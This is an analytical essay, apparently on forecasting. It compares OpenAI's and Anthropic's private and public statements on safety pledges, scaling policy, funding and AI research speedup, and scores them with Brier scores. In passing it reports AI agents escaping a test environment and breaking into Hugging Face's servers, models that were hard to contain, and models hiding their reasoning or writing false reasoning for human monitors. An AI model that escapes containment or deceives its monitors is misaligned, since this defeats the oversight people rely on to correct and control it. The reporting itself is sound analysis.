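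The team's share of computing power also depends on the speed of its chips. If the team's 1% to 2% is a share of chips, and those older chips ran at half the average speed, the team got only 0.5% to 1% of the computing power.

### OpenAI's account of the pledge

The wording of the promise changed as people repeated it. In August 2023, the podcaster Rob Wiblin introduced an interview with Leike by saying that 20% of OpenAI's "computational resources" would go to the project, without mentioning that the total was fixed. In a 2024 letter, Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research.

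Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company continued to uphold the commitment, NDTV reported. But he wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not to one team. Altman made much the same point in a post the next day.

| Date | Speaker | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI | Compute secured to date | Aligning superintelligence |
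| August 2023 | Wiblin | OpenAI's computational resources | The Superalignment project |
| 22 July 2024 | Five senators | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| 31 July 2024 | Kwon | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon was right that OpenAI had never reserved all the compute for one team. The 2023 announcement mentioned many teams, so a small share for Superalignment doesn't by itself prove a breach. The change of purpose is harder to defend, because in 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of current products as separate.

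The broader purpose makes the promise much easier to keep. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's existing models, once part of his old team's job, had become a project for probably more than a hundred people elsewhere in the company. That work made ChatGPT a better product, and OpenAI would have paid for much of it without any pledge. If it counts as a safety effort, OpenAI may already have been close to 20% when it made the promise. The monitoring system that Constantin described in August 2026 would count too, although monitoring models for dangerous behaviour is different from researching how to align them.

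Knowing how much compute other teams devoted to superintelligence would help, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the company did not plan to honour its commitment, so Kwon's answer meant he didn't have to give one.

Staff departures make it doubtful that other teams filled the gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, estimated that nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and projects can continue after people leave. Still, a company that was moving a fifth of its 2023 compute into this research would normally need more people to use it.

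After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered another justification. They emphasised rigorous testing and "empirical understanding", which Kahn took as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. A company can reasonably change its mind about which research is useful, but if OpenAI had done so by early 2024, it could have announced that it was revising the pledge. That summer, it instead told the senators that it was upholding the pledge.

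### Scoring the statements

The numerical test compares the pledge with a baseline forecast that the alignment team's share of compute would stay the same. If the actual share was 1.5%, the midpoint of the sources' range, a reader who took the pledge to mean 5% in the first year was wrong by 3.5 percentage points, and one who expected 20% was wrong by 18.5. OpenAI never published the previous alignment team's share, but the baseline would have been less accurate than the 5% reading only if that share was above 5%, which seems unlikely because the previous team was even smaller.

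The private statements contain no percentages, so they are tested with a yes-or-no question: would the Superalignment team receive at least 5% of OpenAI's compute in its first year? The answer was no, if the sources' estimate is roughly right. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate what a reader might reasonably have inferred from each statement alone. Error is measured by the Brier score, where lower is better.

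| Statement | Date | Inferred chance of "yes" | Error | Was it a prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | July 2023 | 50% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Altman's email about $1 billion | Late 2022 | 60% | 0.36 | Yes |
| Public pledge | 5 July 2023 | 80% | 0.64 | Yes |
| Leike's email to directors | March to November 2023 | 25% | 0.06 | Only if he wrote before the refusals began |
| Murati's reply | July 2023 to May 2024 | 5% | Below 0.01 | No |

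Other readers would choose other probabilities, but the ranking would stay much the same. Readers who were persuaded by the pledge that the team would probably get its 5% did worse than the baseline, and those who concluded from Leike's email that it probably wouldn't did better. Murati's near-perfect score doesn't count as a successful forecast, because she was describing refusals that had already happened.

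Leike's email is a less impressive forecast than its score suggests. In the July 2023 interview he said that the 20% commitment assured the team that "there will be compute to do this", and that he was "pretty optimistic" about getting more if the team had a good use for it. If he had already told the board that safety came third, it seems that either the pledge had changed his expectations or he was keeping his doubts out of a podcast that was also helping him recruit. If he wrote to the board later, he had the benefit of experience.

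Outsiders couldn't have used the email anyway, since they learned of it only in April 2026. The pledge, which they had in July 2023, already contained the best reasons for caution. OpenAI had named no yearly amount and no one to check the total, and the team would have to compete for chips with products that earned money. A reader who noticed this might have lowered the 80% to 50% or less, and would have matched or beaten the baseline without seeing any leaked documents.

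The four years end on 5 July 2027. OpenAI could still supply the full amount by then under the narrowest reading of the pledge, and doing so would take very little of its current compute. To show that it had done so, OpenAI would need to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that amount its teams had since used to work on aligning superintelligence.

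## OpenAI's other private and public statements, 2015 to 2026

The Superalignment case concerns one promise over less than a year. OpenAI's private record covers a much longer period, because Musk's lawsuit exposed years of correspondence and former leaders Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever kept files on Sam Altman. The April 2026 magazine article on the alignment team's compute describes both files, which its reporters read.

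### Promises among the founders

In 2015, while trying to persuade Musk to help start an AI lab, Altman emailed him that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and wrote that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation".

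On his blog that year, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal. He told Musk much the same thing in their private emails. But Musk was known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his money, so the emails add little to the blog as evidence of what Altman believed.

The sentence about regulation is easy to test because the word "all" means that opposing any regulation would contradict it. In 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should oversee advanced AI models. *Time* reported that OpenAI had successfully lobbied in 2022 and 2023 to weaken planned European rules. In 2024 the company publicly opposed a California bill that would have required safety testing, although some of the bill's provisions resembled what Altman had proposed to the Senate. The reporters wrote that OpenAI also began making threats in private,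 and a legislative aide told them of "increasingly cunning, deceptive behavior". More recently, Brockman committed $50 million of his own money to a political group that opposes candidates who favour regulating AI, while OpenAI's official position is that it doesn't fund such groups.

A company can support regulation in general and still think a particular bill is bad. But anyone who took the 2015 email literally or relied on the Senate testimony would have made the wrong forecast.

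In late 2015, Musk wrote to a colleague, "We should say that we are starting with a $1B funding commitment," and privately promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He controlled the money, but he gave $38 million, less than 4% of the total. The promise had no deadline, and Musk left in early 2018, about five months after the other founders resisted his demand for majority control. The email was also less private than it looks, because the words "we should say" show that he was helping to draft a public announcement.

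Brockman's diary was a better guide to OpenAI's later structure than Altman's assurances to early recruits. Altman had told them that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to join. In the November 2017 entry that Musk's lawyers quoted, Brockman wrote that he couldn't promise this. To illustrate with invented percentages, someone who believed what the recruits heard might have put the chance of OpenAI having a for-profit arm by the end of 2019 at 20%, while someone who had read the diary might have said 60%. OpenAI did create a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, so these forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

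Both statements were private, but Altman needed the recruits to accept low salaries, while Brockman was writing in his diary and had nobody to persuade. The diary is probably only slightly better evidence than other inside sources, though, because the founders were openly discussing a for-profit structure among themselves that autumn.

The diary is a worse guide to what Brockman wanted for himself. In one entry from this period, he was content not to get rich from OpenAI as long as nobody else did. Elsewhere he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. According to a legal deposition, he now seems to own a stake worth about $20 billion. Someone who had read only the first entry would have badly misjudged him, though neither entry is about safety.

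Private documents can also make a company look more dangerous than it turns out to be. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, according to interviews and records from the time. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, was appalled. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. If the plan had leaked before executives dropped it, the leak would have been authentic and alarming, but anyone who predicted from it that OpenAI would go ahead would have been wrong.

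### The charter clause and the Microsoft deal

The 2018 charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it came from Amodei. He has said that he began drafting the charter early that year and argued for the promise over weeks of conversations with Altman and Brockman. People at OpenAI called the clause "merge and assist".

In spring 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei led the safety team and had helped pitch the deal, but many of his colleagues feared that Microsoft would insert terms that overrode the charter. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that put preserving the clause first, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger.

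Amodei says he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei left in 2020 to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has a reason to tell the story this way. But he kept detailed notes for years, marked "Private: Do Not Share", and his claim about the provision is specific enough to check against the contract.

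Amodei said that the provision had betrayed 80% of the charter. That may be too strong, because the charter never mentions a merger, and OpenAI could still have stopped competing and lent a rival its researchers without Microsoft's permission to merge. But the charter's commitment to help a rival had become harder to carry out, and the public had no way of knowing.

In this case the private promise failed sooner than the public one. Altman's assurance to Amodei held for a few months at most. The charter stayed on OpenAI's website, and nobody outside the company could have shown that OpenAI had broken it. The contract was a better guide to what OpenAI would do than either promise, because Microsoft could enforce it. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents now describe the charter as so diluted that it is meaningless.

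### Safety approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

In December 2022, Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved various features in GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, which let users retrain the model for specific tasks and use it as a personal assistant. As another director, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about a "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman hadn't mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

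The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo comes from memos Sutskever sent to three fellow directors in autumn 2023. With help from colleagues, he had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with his own commentary. According to the memos, Altman apparently told Murati that the model didn't need safety approval, and cited the general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative later called the matter "not a big deal".

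Sutskever was trying to persuade the board to remove Altman, and the first item in his memo's opening list of Altman's alleged habits is "Lying". Murati, who gave him material, became interim chief executive when the board removed Altman. Amodei, whose notes reach similar conclusions, had become a competitor. The reporters who read both collections describe an accumulation of alleged deceptions, many of which a reader might dismiss in isolation. They found no single conclusive piece of evidence in either collection.

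Kwon's message deserves more weight than the commentary around it because he wrote it before the dispute became public, in answer to a simple question, and stayed at OpenAI as an executive. But it establishes only that Altman misdescribed Kwon's view, and Altman may have simply misunderstood him. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or how thoroughly anyone tested it.

The memos therefore support the narrow forecast that Altman's assurances about safety approval would sometimes turn out to be wrong when someone checked. A later episode fits this forecast. In February 2024, after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories, he assured staff that the company's safety teams had been "looped in". Leike then wrote to ask him not to give the false impression that the safety teams had approved the plan.

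In February 2026, Altman's words to staff were again a poor guide to what OpenAI would do. The Pentagon was threatening to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In an internal memo, Altman called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry" and claimed that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. He had already been negotiating with the Pentagon for at least two days, and on the night the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired, he announced that the military would use OpenAI's models. The memo may have described his views on weapons accurately, but any employees who took it to mean that OpenAI would stand with Anthropic saw within days that it would not.

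OpenAI's public statements about Altman's dismissal in 2023 also revealed little. The board said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". OpenAI then hired a law firm to review the events. In March 2024, it announced that Altman would stay, in a statement of about 800 words that acknowledged a "breakdown in trust". People involved said that the firm presented its findings orally and never wrote a report. There is therefore no report for a leak or lawsuit to reveal, although a court could still question the people who heard the briefings.

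### Shorter release cycles and a disputed reorganisation

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns OpenAI's safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company that year after a reorganisation meant to integrate its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo to employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web. WIRED, which saw the memo, reports that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research.

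Chen also told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly". His sentence about launch decisions promises something but gives no number. The remark about release cycles is more useful because it describes current work to people who would notice an error. It is also an awkward admission for a company that has to test each model before release. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded from it that testers would have less time.

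The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The number of people doing the assessments before and after July would be a better test than whether a team of that name still exists.

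### The October 2026 firings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

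When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Each has since described a more specific reason that the company gave in private (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026; The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). On 8 October the three answered these reasons in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also published.

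| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave in private, by the employee's account | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | This was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

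Forlini reports that OpenAI responded on 9 October with a public statement and an internal memo. In public it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It told *Fortune* there was a pattern of misconduct, but didn't connect the misconduct to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

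The memo to staff deserves little extra trust for being internal. OpenAI wrote it during a press dispute, for people who knew the three dismissed employees and were talking about the case, and must have expected it to leak. The conversations in which OpenAI dismissed the three would be better evidence of its reasons, but outsiders have only the employees' accounts of them. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal orally, not in writing.

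Korbak and Balesni accept that they shared information with outside organisations, but say their jobs required it. OpenAI says they broke clear policies. Both accounts could be partly true if the written policies were clear but managers had tolerated looser practice, especially during an investigation that Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe as unprecedented in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

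By 9 October, OpenAI had not said what the three shared, who received it, or which rules they broke. The letter mentions rumours that someone had shared a "board-level memo". The three say OpenAI never raised this allegation with them, and they also deny leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. Knowing whether OpenAI tolerated the same conduct from other employees would help most. Without that information, the firings are weak evidence about the company's attitude to safety, because even a careful lab would dismiss people who passed on secrets without permission.

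The letter does raise a concern that outsiders can check, which is that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators "much more limited access and scope". In September Altman had promised independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said it had not abandoned its commitment.

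OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations followed in November, so its public statement was accurate about the contracts. The worst outcome the employees feared did not happen. Their worry about narrower access was more accurate, since the agreements gave the evaluators less access than Altman had promised. The letter and the publicity may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR, so the outcome doesn't show that the employees' fear was unreasonable when they wrote the letter.

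When describing his qualifications in the letter, Korbak mentions in passing that he had been investigating a drop in *chain-of-thought monitorability* in Astra-class models. Monitorability is the extent to which people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The drop may matter more for safety than the dispute, and it fits what OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly about monitorability getting worse. Neither the letter nor Pachocki's statements show whether OpenAI would delay a model because of it.

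### What staff say about the pace of development

In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Korbak and colleagues. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. The signers included Pachocki, Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Korbak and colleagues also report that Wang had coined the term "pacing".

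The statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The statement is good evidence that worry about the speed of progress was common inside the labs and reached senior management. But signing required nothing of OpenAI, which could have gone on releasing models at any speed without contradicting the statement.

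OpenAI paused some work on Astra that August. The results of the cyberattack tests and the company's existing safety framework are simpler explanations for the pause, though a reader of the petition might count it as a successful prediction.

By November, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Her account relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

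Two dozen sources is a large number for this kind of story, and the claims about hidden reasoning are consistent with the drop Korbak was investigating. But Mills's figure covers sources on two companies, including some people outside both, so it doesn't show how many people at OpenAI share the fear. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones.

It is hard to predict from the fear whether OpenAI will release its models. The company will hold them back if its executives share the fear, but will release them anyway if the executives put profits ahead of safety, as several employees told Mills they feared. The employees are good witnesses to what the models did in tests, but few of them will decide when a model goes on sale.

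An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that "could" slow the pace of releases. Anthropic likewise said that it might hold models back. OpenAI's statement would be true whether or not releases slowed. One test is whether the average gap between its major models is longer in the year after November 2026 than in the year before. Based on Chen's memo, the baseline forecast would be that the gaps stay short or shrink further. Even a longer gap might have another cause, because the US government had already forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 in 2026.

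### The foundation's $1 billion

The OpenAI Foundation's public promise to invest at least $1 billion by 24 March 2027 is far easier to check, though it doesn't specify how the money will be split between curing disease and AI resilience. People at OpenAI had mentioned this sum twice before, in Musk's 2015 email and Altman's 2022 email about the alignment problem, but both emails were private and set no deadline.

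A running total of the foundation's spending since March is hard to find. At an even pace, it would have spent about $700 million by 5 December 2026, 256 days into the 365-day period. Spending less by then wouldn't be a breach, because foundations often make a few large grants late in the year.

The foundation can probably afford to keep the promise. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that would be worth $260 billion at the $1 trillion valuation reported for a possible stock-market listing. The promised sum is less than 0.4% of that. But the stake isn't cash, so the foundation may have to sell shares or raise money another way. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people oversee the business and decide how quickly the foundation spends.

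In March, people could also disagree about what "invest" means. If the foundation awards a five-year grant of $500 million and pays out $100 million in the first year, it could count either figure. It could also count shares it buys in a biotechnology company, which it might later sell at a profit. A forecaster should decide in advance whether to count awards or payments. Spending on outside groups that test AI models may well improve safety, but it doesn't give OpenAI's own safety researchers more chips.

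The foundation may publish its own total in March 2027, but confirmation from its tax returns will take longer. American charities report their grants to the tax authorities each year, usually naming the larger domestic recipients, and have between five and eleven months after the year ends to file. If the foundation's accounts follow the calendar year, a return filed in 2027 should cover its spending up to December 2026, and one filed in 2028 should cover its spending in the last twelve weeks before the deadline.

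## Anthropic's staff memos, scaling policy and stock-market filing

Anthropic's most revealing documents are ones the company published itself or that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent to the whole staff, whereas much of OpenAI's private record became public through a lawsuit and former colleagues' files. Outsiders can also compare the public and private versions of one Anthropic report.

### The pause commitment

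Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other lab had a safety framework. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models grew more capable. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote in the policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced beyond its ability to follow the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

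Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and kept the commitment, but relaxed some of the rules around it. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Instead, it would trigger further tests and faster preparation of those safeguards. The longest allowed gap between full evaluations grew from three months to six. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

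| Version | Date | When Anthropic must stop or delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | When its models outgrow its ability to follow the required safety procedures |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | When it lacks adequate safeguards for a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Only in two situations that depend on what competitors are doing |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safety standards are now recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

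An appendix retains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, though labs are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

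Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a blog post. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a slower laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. This uncertainty left the company with a weak case for asking governments to act, at a time when US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called its strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would undermine the policy's purpose.

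Other statements put more emphasis on competition. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to *Business Insider*.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now expect it to make only the safety efforts that don't interfere much with its business. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

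In Anthropic's defence, it had always said the policy would change, and it changed it openly before reaching the higher levels, so it never literally broke its promise to pause. But a promise to stop at a dangerous point is useful only if it is still in force when the company gets there. Anthropic also says it recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. A forecaster reading the 2023 pledge should have asked what Anthropic would do without that help.

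The policy did affect how Anthropic used its resources. To meet the third safety level, the company developed *classifiers*, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage that it had failed to notice. Without the company's own disclosure, outsiders would probably have recorded the promise as fully kept.

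### The message about Gulf money

On 20 July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. WIRED first reported the message, and other outlets repeated long extracts. Amodei wrote that there was "a truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East", $100 billion or more, according to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). He thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He acknowledged that the deals would enrich "dictators", but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

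The plan contrasted with Amodei's public position. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had called for a coalition of democracies to secure the supply chain for powerful AI and keep adversaries from getting key resources such as chips. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) describes the plan as a reversal of the company's past opposition to funding from authoritarian regimes. Earlier in 2024, CNBC had reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the stake that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. A company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund bought much of that stake, but the money went to FTX's creditors.

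Amodei's private message was a better guide to what followed than the public statements were. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors including the Qatar Investment Authority. In February 2026 it raised another $30 billion in a round that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led. As an invented example, suppose someone who had read only the public statements gave a 30% chance that a Gulf state's fund would invest directly in Anthropic within a year of the message, and someone who had also read the message gave 85%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.49 and 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a 50% baseline. Whatever the exact percentages, the person who had read the message is unlikely to have made the worse forecast.

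The message was a good predictor partly because the news was unwelcome. Amodei controlled the decision and was defending it to employees, many of whom had joined a company that warned about autocrats using AI. He had a motive to exaggerate the reasons for taking the money, but no motive to invent the plan. He must also have known that a message to the whole company could leak, so secrecy added little to its value as evidence.

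The American Bazaar reports that the message also said Anthropic would not build data centres in the region. In it, Amodei defended taking the money by arguing that other technology companies were already making deals with the Gulf states and that, because nobody had managed to stop this collectively, Anthropic was "now stuck with it as an individual company".

Seven months later, Anthropic gave nearly the same argument for dropping its general promise to pause. In both cases it favoured a restriction that bound everyone, failed to get it, and declined to be bound alone. The message didn't mention the scaling policy, and few readers would have made the connection in July 2025. But a reader who did could have judged the pause commitment less likely to last, because a leader's reasons for one decision can help predict others, even on very different subjects.

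### The memo about OpenAI and the Pentagon

Amodei sent the other well-known memo on Friday 27 February 2026, three days after version 3.0 of the policy came out. OpenAI had just announced its agreement with the Pentagon, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had said he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label would cut the company off from military business.

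Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reports that Amodei apparently posted the memo on Slack to all employees. In it he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many of Sam Altman's comments "straight up lies". The Information first reported the 1,600-word memo the following Wednesday. It contrasts the memo with Amodei's calm in public, even after a Pentagon official had called him a liar with a "God-complex".

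Amodei soon apologised and walked back the memo, in which he had also called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons" (Fortune, 2026). He apologised publicly during a dispute with the government, so the apology doesn't show that he had changed his mind about Altman, whom he had already criticised in his notes at OpenAI.

The memo's tone is a clear example of a leader being franker in private, but its content added almost nothing to what Amodei's public statements already indicated about Anthropic's conduct. Most of it concerned a competitor he had strong reasons to dislike, and he was writing to people who had just watched that competitor take a customer from them. He had already publicly refused two specific uses, and the company kept to that refusal. When the formal designation came in March, Anthropic promised to challenge it in court instead of accepting the Pentagon's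 terms.

The refusal was risky for Anthropic. Hegseth had said that all US military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with the company, although Amodei argued that the designation was narrower. Fortune (2026) later described the designation as one of two government actions that potentially threatened the company's existence. A lab that didn't care about these limits could have signed, so the refusal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the anger in the memo. The commercial harm was not immediate. Goldman reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion by early March, up 36% in two weeks, and attributes the company's growth partly to demand for its coding models.

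Readers could also have wrongly concluded from the refusal and the phrase "safety theater" that Anthropic would stay out of warfare. Goldman cites a *Washington Post* report that, in the same week, the US military was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran, through a system built by the software company Palantir. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's stated limits, as long as people decided which targets to strike.

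### How much AI was speeding up the research

In 2026, Anthropic and METR published several accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to test each model and correct mistakes. METR also read the private version of one of the reports, which allows an unusually direct comparison of public and private statements.

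Anthropic's earlier public evidence was thin. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people have difficulty judging such things. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*), but that share doesn't measure how much faster the models are improving.

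The company published its next risk report on 14 August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wording. The table shows both beside the statements that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Intended readers | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Everyone | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | METR and Anthropic's staff | "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
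| Early November | First amendment to the stock-market filing | Investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Everyone | About twice as fast |
| 9 November | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Everyone | This model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | Investors | Anthropic has met the threshold |

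The public sentence in August was consistent with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

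A reader of the public version might reasonably have guessed an acceleration of 1.5 (an invented figure), while a reader of the private one would have guessed about 1.97. In its main analysis, METR later estimated the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9. The baseline forecast of 1, meaning no acceleration, is off by 0.9. Relative to that error, the public version scores 0.56 and the private one 0.92, where 1 is perfect. METR used Anthropic's data, so its estimate isn't fully independent. The comparison still favours the private version, and Anthropic had written both at about the same time about the same quantity.

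METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed account from outside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team studied test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't try the unreleased models itself. It used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before.

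METR's confidence interval for the figure of 1.9 ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the team thought "about twice as fast" was likely, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. These findings concern tasks with clearly gradable answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

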